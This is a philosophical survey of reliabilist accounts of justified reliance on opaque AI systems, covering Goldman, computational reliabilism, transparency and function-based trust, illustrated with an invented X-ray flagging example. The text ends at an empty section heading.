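# Reliabilist accounts of justified reliance on AI and the role of human supervision

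## Reliance, trust and justified belief

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief. These theories hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Philosophers first developed the idea for human faculties such as sight and memory. Some have since applied it to artificial intelligence, because people increasingly act on the outputs of systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands. On a reliabilist account, people can be justified in relying on such a system if, as they actually use it, it gets things right often enough.

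Suppose a hospital installs an AI system that flags chest X-rays that appear to show a collapsed lung, a condition in which air leaks into the space around the lung and keeps it from expanding. A doctor in the emergency department sees a flag and prepares to treat the patient. Neither she nor the company that built the system can say what in the image triggered the flag. The question of whether she is justified in believing the flag is easy to confuse with the question of whether she may trust the system.

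### Reliance and trust

Reliance is a broader and less disputed notion than trust. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, in which relying on a person, an artefact or a natural process means acting on the supposition that it will behave in a certain way. For example, a sailor relies on the tide to peak at half past eight. Reliance does not require belief, since someone can cross a rickety bridge while doubting that it will hold. But relying on a diagnostic AI usually involves belief, as when a doctor supposes that the system has read an X-ray correctly and so comes to think that the patient has a collapsed lung.

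Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what else it requires. In their survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) call this addition the "extra factor". For example, patients rely on a physician's training, but they also expect her to act in their interest. People also rely on objects such as lamps and cars, but they cannot sensibly expect loyalty from them.

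The usual test for the extra factor is whether a failure could leave you feeling betrayed rather than just disappointed. It comes from Annette Baier, whose 1986 work began the modern discussion. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates it with a colleague who walks past your door every day at five to twelve, which you come to use as your cue to go and teach. If he fails to appear one day, you may be disappointed, but you have no complaint against him. If he had promised to knock and forgot, you would have a complaint and might feel betrayed. Baier's own wording was a little softer than the usual version. She wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", and according to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, most later writers have ignored the possibility of being let down without being betrayed.

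Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses this test to argue that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He argues against the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines treated the technology itself, along with the people and organisations behind it, as a possible object of trust. Ryan breaks trust down into confidence that the other party will act as expected, belief in its competence, vulnerability if it fails, the possibility of betrayal, and the right kind of motive. An AI system can meet the first three conditions but not the last two. Some philosophers require the trusted party to act from goodwill, and an AI system feels nothing towards the people who depend on it. Others require it to recognise an obligation and to be an appropriate target of blame, and Ryan thinks AI cannot meet that requirement either.

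A "rational" account defines trusting someone as predicting from their past conduct that they will perform. AI could be trusted in this sense, but Ryan denies that the account describes trust. He borrows a case about an employer who treats the women on his staff decently only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but if they know his motive, they rely on him without trusting him.

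Ryan also worries that if a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision system, saying that the car broke someone's trust draws attention away from the manufacturer. This practical argument seems stronger than his conceptual one, which depends on accepting a motive-based account of trust. Such accounts have their own problems. Nguyen, for example, mentions Onora O'Neill's observation that one may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill from her.

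Nguyen also rejects the assumption that only agents can be objects of trust. Climbers trust a rope, and walkers trust the ground, when they rely on it and have stopped asking whether it will hold. If it gives way, their shock resembles what people feel when their own memory or hands fail them. Nguyen is describing a state of mind, not suggesting that anyone should blame the rope, so a doctor can trust an AI system in this sense. Whether she should is a separate question, because this kind of trust involves not checking. Baier's followers also contrast trust with checking, but for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of her view, people who monitor and constrain someone may rely on that person but do not trust them. On this view, a hospital that has a doctor review every flag would be relying on its system without trusting it, which seems sensible.

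All these writers accept that people can rely on AI, so one can ask when that reliance is justified without settling the dispute about trust. Ryan's point about responsibility holds either way. When a flag is wrong, a person or an organisation will have to answer for it.

### Process reliabilism

Most later work on reliabilism starts from the version Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He began with ways of forming beliefs that everyone regards as poor, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, and argued that their common feature is that they often lead to error. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He proposed that this difference explains why we count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified. On his account, whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it.

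Suppose a woman with good eyesight reads the number 38 on the front of an approaching bus, while a man who has left his glasses at home guesses 38. Both are right, but only her belief is justified, because reading a number at that distance with good eyesight usually gives the right answer and guessing usually does not.

On this view, justification comes in degrees. In Goldman's example, a man who thinks he has seen a mountain goat is better justified if he had a good look from 30 yards than if he caught a glimpse from far off. A process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable to justify a belief, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman declined to specify how reliable a process must be, because the everyday notion of justification is itself vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) adds only that the share of true beliefs must be well above one half.

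Two details of Goldman's theory matter for machines. First, he treats a process as a general type that turns inputs of a certain kind into beliefs. A single episode is either right or wrong, so only a repeatable type can be right 80 per cent of the time. Second, he left open whether a "tendency" to produce truth means the actual long-run frequency or what would happen across realistic alternative circumstances. In ordinary life people assume that the two roughly agree, but that assumption is harder to justify for a system that its makers tested in one hospital and sold to another.

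The other detail is where the process begins and ends. Goldman confined it, "with some hesitation", to events inside the believer's nervous system, which excludes the computation behind an X-ray flag. Goldberg has argued for a wider boundary, using the case of testimony. One person sees something under conditions slightly too poor for a justified belief and tells a second person, who listens carefully and has no reason for doubt. Goldberg holds that the second person's belief is not justified either, because of the flaw in the first person's perception. If he is right, the reliability of a source counts towards the justification of those who believe it. His argument concerns human speakers, and extending it to a machine is a further step, though a natural one, since the doctor's conclusion will be no more reliable than the flag, however carefully she reasons from it.

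### Defeaters

Goldman saw that a reliable process is not enough to justify a belief. He imagined a man called Jones, whose parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia at the age of seven and later developed false memories of that time. Jones's memories are accurate. He has excellent reason to believe his parents but still believes the memories. Goldman judged these beliefs unjustified, even though a reliable process produced them. Epistemologists call evidence like the parents' testimony a defeater, because it removes or weakens the justification that a belief would otherwise have.

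To deal with the Jones case, Goldman added a condition. The belief must still come from a reliable process, but the believer must also have had no other reliable process available that would have led him to give it up. Jones could have thought through what his parents told him, and he would then have stopped believing the memories.

Suppose the radiology department emails its staff that the AI system is misreading films from a new X-ray machine. A doctor who has read the email but keeps accepting the system's flags on those films is in Jones's position, even if the email turns out to be mistaken. A colleague who never received the email is not, because Goldman did not think that believers must always gather new evidence. He meant that they should recall the evidence they already have and work out what it implies. That seems about right for a man and his childhood memories, but it is more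 doubtful for a hospital, which ought to be checking whether its equipment works.

Critics have objected to the wording of the condition, partly because evidence against a belief can itself be discredited. For example, a friend tells Alice that the red vase in front of her is really a white one under red light, and then a second friend explains that the first was joking. Alice's original belief should then be justified again, but the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Goldman's formula has trouble with cases of this kind. The verdict on Jones does not depend on that formula.

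### External and internal justification

Apart from its condition on defeaters, Goldman's theory requires very little of the believer. He argued that someone who learned a fact from good evidence and has since forgotten the evidence can still believe it justifiably, even if she could not defend it. External justification of this kind depends on whether the process that produced the belief is in fact reliable, whether or not the believer can show that it is, while internal justification depends on reasons that the believer has and can give. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) presents reliabilism as a sharp break with an internalist tradition that goes back at least to Descartes.

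Many philosophers think the break went too far. Beddor retells Keith Lehrer's story about a man called Truetemp. During an operation, a surgeon secretly implants a very accurate thermometer, wired to a device that puts thoughts about the temperature into Truetemp's head. He later finds himself believing that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he does not check. The belief is correct, and the process behind it is extremely reliable. Lehrer held that the belief is still unjustified, because Truetemp has no reason to think he can tell the temperature so precisely. Reliabilists have several replies. Jack Lyons, for instance, requires that beliefs not reached by inference come from a faculty that developed through learning and innate constraints, which excludes the implant. This requirement is not much help with a doctor who infers a diagnosis from a flag on a screen, because it applies only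 to beliefs not reached by inference.

Her situation could easily resemble Truetemp's. She might find an AI tool on the ward computer, know nothing about how anyone tested it, and start accepting its flags. If the tool happened to be excellent, her beliefs would have external but not internal justification. Conversely, a hospital might buy a bad system because of a thorough-looking study whose figures the vendor had made up. The staff would then have good reasons, from their perspective, for relying on it. Philosophers usually discuss this second situation using the example of a demon who feeds someone a lifetime of illusions. A common intuition is that the victim's beliefs are justified even though nearly all of them are false.

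In high-stakes work, neither a system's reliability nor the user's reasons for relying on it seem sufficient alone. A doctor's reasons for using a system don't help patients if the system is unreliable. But a doctor who has to defend a decision to a patient or a court needs reasons she can state, and so does a hospital deciding whether to buy the system.

Those reasons cannot come from the system's own outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her petrol gauge reads. When it reads full, she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After many repetitions she infers that the gauge is reliable, without ever having checked the tank. A ward that counted every accepted flag as a success for its AI would make the same mistake. To avoid it, someone has to compare the flags with an independent source, such as a CT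 scan.

### Epistemic opacity

With many tools, a user can also get internal justification by following the steps and seeing that they are sound. Users of AI mostly cannot do this. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every step that bears on whether the result is right. A spreadsheet is opaque to someone who has not looked at its formulas, but stops being opaque once she has studied them. Humphreys called a process *essentially* opaque to a person when the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. He thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any individual or group to reproduce or understand.

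Large scientific teams divide their work so that no single member understands all of it, but someone can normally vouch for each part. A long computation, by contrast, has parts that nobody has ever inspected. Humphreys was writing about simulations, which at least start from models that scientists wrote down. Scientists specify less in advance for the neural networks behind most image-reading AI. Training adjusts millions of numerical settings until the outputs fit a set of examples, and a doctor cannot check any one of those settings against anatomy.

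However, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that scholars have long recognised opacity in natural, psychological and social processes, and that much of what happens in our own brains is inaccessible to us even where we can track the inputs and outputs. The woman at the bus stop knows nothing about the processing in her visual system, so if opacity alone made reliance unjustified, she would not be justified in believing that her bus was coming.

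This is a large part of reliabilism's appeal as an account of AI. The comparison with eyesight also shows that a new AI system lacks a history of testing. People have tested their eyes against touch, and against what others report seeing, all their lives. For a new AI system, someone has to supply a substitute for that history. Computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed for computer simulations and others have since applied to machine learning, is an attempt to specify what the substitute should contain.

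### The X-ray example in numbers

Suppose the invented hospital runs its system on 10,000 chest films, of which 200 (2 per cent) show a collapsed lung and 9,800 do not. The system flags 95 per cent of the films that show one and clears 95 per cent of those that do not.

In medical statistics, *sensitivity* is how often the system flags films that show the condition, and *specificity* is how often it clears films that don't. Both are 95 per cent here. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged films that show the condition.

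Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to mix up. Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with a collapsed lung whom the system flags, while positive predictive value is the proportion of flagged patients who have a collapsed lung. The doctor in the emergency department sees a flag but does not yet know what is wrong with the patient, so she needs the positive predictive value. This depends on how common the condition is as well as on the system, so the two rates of 95 per cent do not determine it. It is also the figure closest to what Goldman meant by reliability, because if the doctor forms beliefs by accepting each flag, it is the proportion of those beliefs that are true.

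## How an opaque system's output can be justified

If someone has measured the X-ray system's positive predictive value, the doctor knows how often its flags have been right. She still needs grounds for expecting that rate to hold for the next flag. She cannot get them by working through the computation, but computational reliabilism offers another way.

### From checking steps to relying on a process

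Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, began by asking why epistemic opacity should threaten knowledge. They traced the worry to a view of computation as a long argument, whose conclusion you may believe only if you have access to every step and can check it in a finite time. Someone who knew a computer's circuits thoroughly could do this for a program that prints a short greeting, but nobody could do it for a large simulation, so on this view nobody would be justified in believing the simulation's results.

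Durán and Formanek gave up the demand for checking and adapted Goldman's theory instead. On their account, a person is justified in believing a proposition about the results of a computer simulation if the simulation is reliable and the belief results from it. The proposition can be specific, such as the claim that the Arctic will warm as theory predicts, or general, such as the claim that the results are accurate enough for their intended use.

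In the invented hospital, the X-ray system takes the place of the simulation, and p is the proposition that this patient has a collapsed lung. If the system is reliable and the doctor's belief comes from its flag, her belief is justified despite the system's opacity. This is Goldman's theory applied to a computer instead of eyesight or memory. Durán and Formanek added an account of where a simulation's reliability comes from, and named four sources.

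### Four sources of reliability

They consider verification and validation the strongest. Programmers verify a simulation by checking that the code correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validate it by comparing its results with real-world measurements. A weather simulation could pass verification but fail validation if the code solved its equations correctly but the equations ignored mountains. Verification is harder to apply to machine learning. Programmers don't write equations for a collapsed lung before training a network to recognize one in images, so they have little to verify the code against and must rely mostly on validation.

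Robustness analysis helps when theory and data are not enough to establish whether a result is genuine. Researchers build several models with different structures and look for results that all of them share. Durán and Formanek use the example of Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into areas linked by travel and assumed that people within each area mixed evenly. The two simulations produced very similar timings for the epidemic's peak, but the share of people infected was 5 to 10 per cent higher in the even-mixing model, which the researchers attributed to the mixing assumption. The similar timing is some evidence that the peak was not an artefact of either design. However, the researchers gave both simulations the same starting conditions, so an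 error in those conditions could have affected both results.

Programming techniques also have a history of successful and failed implementations. Designers tend to keep what worked and drop what didn't, so a technique's survival is some evidence in its favour. Failures are informative too. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, cites the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent mechanism to stop a software fault from harming patients. Even a method that has served one field well can introduce errors in another.

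The remaining source is expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions that go into a simulation, and they know roughly what range its results should fall in. Durán and Formanek count as experts both the physicist who understands the theory but not the code and the programmer who understands the code but not the theory. They consider expertise a rather weak source on its own, because individual experts have idiosyncrasies. But they make an exception for climate science, where data are too scarce for much validation and researchers have to rely more on expert judgement.

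### Three types of indicator

In his 2026 chapter, Durán extended the account from simulations to algorithms in general, including neural networks. He replaced the four sources with a larger, open-ended family of reliability indicators, which he sorted into three types.

*Technical performance* includes accuracy, error rates, data handling and the choice of architecture. Developers can assess it through validation. If a system predicts how a disease will progress, for example, they can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease.

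*Computer-based scientific practice* concerns how well developers have built scientific knowledge into a system. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a team led by Richardson used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment. The system represented known relations among diseases, genes and drugs, so the team could connect its suggestion to what biologists already knew about how the virus gets into cells. Durán imagines a second version that suggests a drug from data analysis alone. He thinks researchers should believe that version's suggestion only after relating it to existing knowledge and running clinical trials.

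*Social construction of reliability* concerns how scientists and others come to accept or reject a system's outputs. Durán's example is an ordinary scientific debate, rather than a case of a community making a system reliable by agreeing that it is. After the baricitinib announcement, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be most dangerous for patients with poor immunity. Richardson's team largely accepted this, and the debate clarified when doctors could act on the system's suggestion.

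Durán also revised the definition so that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output *if and only if* a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or at least scientifically valid, most of the time. He adds that, for a system to achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained the algorithm according to a range of reliability indicators.

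The 2018 definition gave only a sufficient condition. With "only if" added, a hospital that buys an unreliable system in good faith is not justified in believing its outputs, however convincing the vendor's study looked. The added sentence about indicators is harder to interpret. A carelessly built system might turn out to be right 99 per cent of the time on every kind of case. That system is reliable, though unlikely, if the sentence describes how people usually achieve reliability, but it is not reliable if following good practice is part of what reliability means. Only the first reading stays close to Goldman's account.

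### Why a good record is not enough

Goldman left open whether reliability is an actual frequency. Durán reads him as favouring frequency, but himself treats reliability as what he calls a propensity. On this view, a reliable system would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, if those cases arose. Deciding which range is appropriate is a separate and difficult question.

He does not argue for this choice at length, but its appeal for AI is easy to see. Suppose the hospital's system has read its first 50 films correctly, and all 50 came from young patients with otherwise healthy lungs. Its frequency of correct outputs is 100 per cent, but nobody knows how well it would read an elderly smoker's film. A new system has no frequency of correct outputs at all, yet it seems wrong to say that it becomes reliable or unreliable only once someone switches it on. Duede (2022)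 also argues that scientists cannot ground their reliance on deep learning models in past reliability alone.

The drawback is that nobody can observe a propensity, so people have to infer it from the record and whatever else they know about the system and its uses. This is why Durán needs indicators other than accuracy. If reliability were just the past frequency of true outputs, counting them would be enough, and expert knowledge and scientific debate would add nothing. Because people have to infer reliability, their estimates of it are always open to revision. Durán accepts that if an algorithm keeps failing, people should eventually conclude that it is unreliable.

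### The classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán tests his account on a notorious neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of people without criminal convictions and the rest of people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. The network relied on facial features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth.

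The network scored 0.9540 on the area under the curve, or AUC. If you pick one photograph at random from each group, the AUC is the probability that the network gives the higher "criminal" score to the one from the criminal group. Guessing would score 0.5. Durán takes the result to mean that the network classified about 95 per cent of faces correctly, but that is a different quantity, which also depends on the score at which the network starts calling a face criminal. He would reject the classifier whichever figure was used.

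To test whether the network had simply memorised its examples, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. This suggests that the real labels corresponded to something in the photographs, but it does not show what that was. Wu and Zhang concluded that they had found a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

Durán judges the classifier unreliable despite its accuracy. He points out that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well while getting their motion fundamentally wrong, and that developers can tune a network's settings and select its data until the accuracy looks good. His main objection is that being a criminal depends on laws and on social and economic circumstances, and that Wu and Zhang did not connect their categories to any of the research on these. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis".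 *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes the problem differently, saying that confidence in the classifier rested on an incorrect indicator because technical accuracy was used in place of scientific practice.

The verdict is hard to dispute, but a reliabilist may not be able to reach it this way. Reliabilists explain justification by reliability or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, by truth-conducive considerations more generally. The woman at the bus stop needed no theory of vision, so the missing criminology should matter only if it affects how often the classifier's outputs are true.

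The network might well do badly on new faces. If the photographs of convicted people came from different sources than the others, it could have learned to recognise the source. The lack of any plausible mechanism linking faces to crime is a good reason to suspect a problem of this kind, and Durán himself wonders whether the accuracy would hold up on a larger and more diverse set of photographs. The share of the network's flags that are correct also depends on how common the criminal group is among the people tested. Assume, generously, that the network had a sensitivity and a specificity of 95 per cent. About 93 per cent of its flags would be correct in the original sample, where about two in five people belonged to the criminal group, but only about 16 per cent would be correct in a population where one person in a hundred did.

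A reliabilist can also ask which proposition the test was about, because a process can be reliable for one proposition and useless for another. At best, Wu and Zhang measured how well the network picked out people with a conviction or a warrant, not how often it is true that someone has a criminal nature that shows in the face. Durán discusses a similar problem in medicine, where a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The finding was statistically accurate, but doctors tend to assume that such predictions reflect the same baseline of care for everyone, although care varies with a patient's background. The model could reliably predict how patients fare under their usual care without reliably identifying who can safely do without it.

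These arguments are all about truth, and they are enough to condemn the classifier. Durán goes further and says that Wu and Zhang have no justification for believing that someone is a criminal from facial traits, however accurately the algorithm classifies photographs. A reliabilist can accept this if accuracy means only agreement with the labels. If it includes being right about new people, Durán is adding a requirement that beliefs must fit into a body of scientific knowledge, which does not come from reliabilism. His wording has moved toward this requirement. In the preprint, *Beyond transparency* (2025), he wrote that people do not assess reliability "exclusively" by high predictive accuracy, and the published chapter omits "exclusively".

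The stricter version would also count against useful systems. The invented X-ray system has no theory of lungs built into it, and neither do many real image classifiers. The X-ray system differs from the face classifier because radiologists already know that a collapsed lung shows up on an X-ray, and a CT scan can settle whether a flag was right. Durán allows for this, accepting that a field's background knowledge, or later scrutiny by its experts, can support the outputs of a system that merely analyses data. But such background knowledge is valuable because it bears on whether the flags are true.

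### Transparency as a rival

Durán presents his account as an alternative to justification by transparency, in which the justification comes from inside the algorithm. As he defines that view, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm did reach it that way.

One of his examples is LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions. It fits a simple model that imitates the opaque one on cases similar to the one being explained. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. A doctor could then compare those factors with what she knows about flu. A computational reliabilist would instead ask how the developers tested the system, what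 medical knowledge they used and how other experts had received the system.

Durán argues that transparency cannot help with the face classifier, because it is circular to cite the functions that computed an output as evidence for that output. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that describing a computation proves its result, but it seems confused as a point about Wu and Zhang. They defended their network mainly by its AUC, an external test that compares outputs with labels people had assigned independently. High accuracy is also one of Durán's own indicators of technical performance. The problem was in the external evidence, so the case does little to distinguish the two approaches.

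An explanation of how a system reaches its outputs can be evidence about its reliability, though not a substitute for it, and can reveal a weakness before many errors occur. Durán recounts a well-known experiment with a classifier that told huskies from wolves partly by whether there was snow in the picture. Someone who knows this can predict that the classifier will mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

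Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, welcomes a reliabilist approach to medical AI but thinks that Durán and his co-authors undervalued some methods of transparency by failing to distinguish different kinds of opacity. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, found Durán's position on transparency unclear, because his earlier work on medicine with a colleague had described transparency both as not always necessary and as necessary but insufficient. Ferrario and Loi think that only the claim that it is unnecessary fits well with reliabilism, at least when the question is whether the AI by itself is reliable.

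An example in Peters's *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) makes the contrast look less sharp. A neuroradiologist diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. When asked for her reasons, she cites plaques in one region, her training on thousands of scans and the high accuracy of her past readings. Nobody demands a full account of what went on in her brain. Peters argues that AI developers can offer similar reasons, including after-the-fact explanations, provided they test whether the explanations are faithful. For example, they can mask the part of an image that an explanation highlights and see whether the system's performance drops.

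Only the plaques in this example resemble transparency. Her training and record are reliability indicators, and most people would want to hear about all three. Peters thinks that scientists need understandable and sufficiently faithful explanations, as well as reliability, to trust the developers of an opaque model. A reliabilist can accept explanations as useful evidence without requiring them for justified belief.

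### Whether users must also have reasons

On the 2018 definition, the doctor who knows nothing about the excellent tool on the ward computer is justified in believing its flags. Durán and Formanek wanted to go further. They observed that ordinary process reliabilists reject the JJ principle, the principle that a method yields justified beliefs only if the method is itself justified. Rejecting it prevents an endless demand for further justification, but it also leaves reliabilists unable to explain why scientists spend so much effort on verification and validation, or how anyone should judge the strength of those methods.

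Their solution has two steps. A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result as long as the simulation she relies on is in fact reliable. But if she thinks that a particular verification procedure is reliable, she has to give reasons for thinking so. The first step involves external justification and the second internal justification, so the account looks like a hybrid.

Ferrario and Loi argue in a footnote that computational reliabilism, despite its name, does not presuppose reliabilism about justification in the usual sense. They hold that an externalist would rely on untested reliability alone, which Durán and Formanek do not recommend. An internalist can agree that evidence of a system's reliability justifies believing its outputs.

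Durán's later formulations have not settled the matter. Duran (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, wrote that we have justification "when we have identified the appropriate reliability indicators". On this wording, the believer, or at least somebody, has to identify the indicators. The 2026 definition requires the algorithm to be reliable but does not mention anyone knowing that it is.

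Perhaps the best way to reconcile these statements is to read "we" collectively. The doctor on the ward doesn't need to have read the validation study. If the hospital's evaluation team has checked it and approved the system on that basis, the team has the reasons and the doctor can rely on its work. The doctor with the unexplained tool is in a worse position, because nobody in her hospital could say why anyone should believe it. This view is a hybrid, but that seems to be an objection more to its label than to its substance, since high-stakes work calls for both reliability and reasons.

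The hybrid loses some of reliabilism's simplicity because people must have reasons to trust their tests, and those tests may also be opaque. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation of neighbourhood segregation that starts from a random arrangement of households. Researchers cannot trust its results if the random number generator is faulty, so they need reasons to trust the generator too. Durán and Formanek call for a chain of reliable processes but admit that they cannot say where it ends. A hospital has to end it somewhere, and comparing flags with CT scans is a sensible place to stop because doctors have independent experience of how well CT scans work.

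### Alvarado's challenges

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) sets out three difficulties that he thinks bear on whether the view is viable. One is explaining how warrant passes from the indicators to the outputs, and why an indicator can credit a system with reliability. A distinguished team can write a bad program, so if the team's expertise is supposed to support the belief that a particular patient has a collapsed lung, something must connect that expertise to the program's flag.

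Durán replies that nothing "spooky" is going on, and compares the case with a microscope. People consider a microscope reliable because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know how to observe, and a scientific community can assess what they report. He declines to say whether indicators have a special property that confers reliability or are merely a means of conferring it. The comparison helps only up to a point, because optics explains why a good lens produces a faithful image, and nobody has an equally good theory of why a given neural network reads X-rays correctly. Validation is fairly direct evidence of reliability, since testers check a sample of the outputs in question. Expertise and scientific debate are less direct evidence, and someone would need to show that systems with these advantages tend to be right more often.

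Alvarado also argues that an artefact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. This seems undeniable if it means that a system works well or badly because of how it is built. A computational reliabilist can accept that and still say that people can learn whether the system works well without looking inside it, as they do with each other's eyesight. Durán's indicators are also less external than he suggests, since they include the choice of architecture, the training settings and the scientific concepts developers built in. He does not require anyone to trace how the system arrived at a particular output.

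Error-related opacity, as Alvarado calls it, seems to be the most serious challenge in practice. According to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, deep learning usually gives the right results, but when it does not, you cannot tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a change in the environment. The hospital can use a measured error rate to estimate how many flags will be wrong, but not to identify which ones or explain why.

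Durán offers a partial answer by linking Pearl's kinds of fault to his types of indicator. A miscalculation points to technical performance, and a flawed method points to scientific practice. A change in the environment may concern either technical performance or the scientific community's expectations. He then asks whether the indicator people relied on was inadequate for the new conditions, incorrect from the start or missing. In one case, the NarxCare system wrongly marked a woman as a drug abuser because prescriptions for her pets appeared under her name. Nobody had checked whether the system could tell one recipient's drugs from another's, so Durán classes this as a missing indicator.

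That is a useful way to organise an inquiry after something has gone wrong, but the diagnosis depended on someone knowing that the pets' prescriptions were among the system's inputs. With an image-reading network, there may be no such fact to find, and investigators could end up knowing only that the system errs on certain films. Durán was answering a different objection, about rare grave errors, and his scheme does not remove the opacity that worries Alvarado.

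### Weighing the indicators

There are no agreed weights for the four sources or the three types of indicator. Durán and Formanek said they could not measure how much reliability each source contributes. Durán holds that an indicator's importance depends on the context, the values at stake and the practices of the community that builds and uses the algorithm. The problems he leaves open include conflicts between indicators and how to order and weigh them.

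Suppose the hospital has to choose between two systems. The first did better in a large test at other hospitals, but its developers never consulted a radiologist. The second did slightly worse in the test, but leading radiologists helped design it and speak well of it. Computational reliabilism provides a list of considerations but no way to combine them. A vendor could exploit this by stressing the indicators its product has, and a critic could stress the ones it lacks. The argument about the face classifier shows how much can depend on whether accuracy or scientific grounding takes priority.

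If indicators are evidence of how often a system is right, researchers could in principle determine their weights empirically, by following many systems over several years and seeing which indicators predicted good performance. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to give the most weight to direct tests on cases like those the hospital will see, and to use the other indicators mainly to judge how far those results extend. This approach serves the goal of having true beliefs about patients, and would not satisfy someone who values scientific understanding for its own sake.

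Uncertain evidence of this kind also suggests that a doctor should have a degree of confidence in a system's trustworthiness, rather than simply believe or disbelieve that it is trustworthy. Ferrario has developed a reliabilist account of these degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences. On his account, a user's credence in an AI system's trustworthiness is justified if it comes from a process of assessment that tends to produce credences that match how trustworthy the system is. Doctors who grow more confident in the X-ray system because its screen looks professional are using a poor process, even if the system deserves that confidence. Adjusting their confidence each time they compare the system's flags with CT scans would be a better process.

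## Accounts that ground trust in a system's design

Computational reliabilists treat how developers built a system as one kind of evidence about how often it will be right. Other philosophers give design a larger role. Views on which justified trust in a system depends on how people designed it, who they were or what they designed it for can be called "design-dependence accounts". Philosophers developed these views for different purposes. One derives an AI's trustworthiness from its functions, another ties knowledge to the proper working of whatever produced the belief, and a third bases trust on the engineers behind a machine or the principles they built it on.

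Reliabilists and design-dependence theorists disagree about a carelessly built X-ray system that happens to be as accurate as a well-designed one. Reliabilists hold that a doctor is equally justified in believing either system's flags. On a design-dependence account, she may be justified only if her hospital bought the well-designed system.

### Trustworthiness and function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) set out to explain how an AI could be trustworthy and not just reliable. They reject accounts based on goodwill or good character, since people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without first deciding whether it has a will. On their view, being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to meet one's obligations. An AI is maximally trustworthy at a task if its disposition to meet its obligations to perform that task is as strong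 as possible, and less trustworthy the further it falls short. Whether someone can call it trustworthy without qualification depends on the context, which determines the relevant tasks and how close to maximally trustworthy the AI must be at each. A hospital's managers and its patients could therefore judge the same machine differently.

AI systems don't make promises, so Simion and Kelp derive an AI system's obligations from its functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, and a heart that beats too irregularly to do this is not working as it should, although it has done nothing wrong. In the same sense, an AI whose function is to detect tumours should detect them.

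A *design function* comes from the designers' intentions. An artefact can have one without ever performing it, as failed inventions do. An *etiological function* comes from a history of success. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so benefited our ancestors, which helps explain why hearts still exist. Cutting is both the design function and the etiological function of a kitchen knife, because its maker meant it to cut and earlier knives cut well enough that people kept making them.

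Simion and Kelp distinguish design functions from etiological functions because designs can be bad. They imagine a cancer-detecting AI whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works exactly as planned, so if we judged it only by its designers' intentions, we would rate it as highly as an AI that finds those tumours. Simion and Kelp hold that etiological functions override design functions when the two conflict. Cancer-detecting AIs continue to exist partly because they find tumours, so one that misses simple tumours is malfunctioning even if it works as designed.

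Only design functions depend on design in the strict sense, and etiological functions override them when the two conflict. Etiological functions depend on what earlier systems of the same kind succeeded in doing, which makes the account closer to reliabilism than its talk of obligations suggests. But the first AI of a new kind has no predecessors whose success could explain its existence. It has only the functions its designers intended, so the account again faces the problem of bad design.

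The account does offer an explanation of the lists of desirable properties in policy documents, which usually give no reason for including one property and leaving out another. According to Simion and Kelp, a property makes an AI trustworthy if it helps the AI meet its functional obligations. A credit-scoring system probably has to be explainable, because people whose mortgage applications fail need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system may not have to explain much to patients, because they would understand little of a complicated diagnosis. Many patients would dispute that, but the example shows how the account can require different properties of different systems.

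### Four objections

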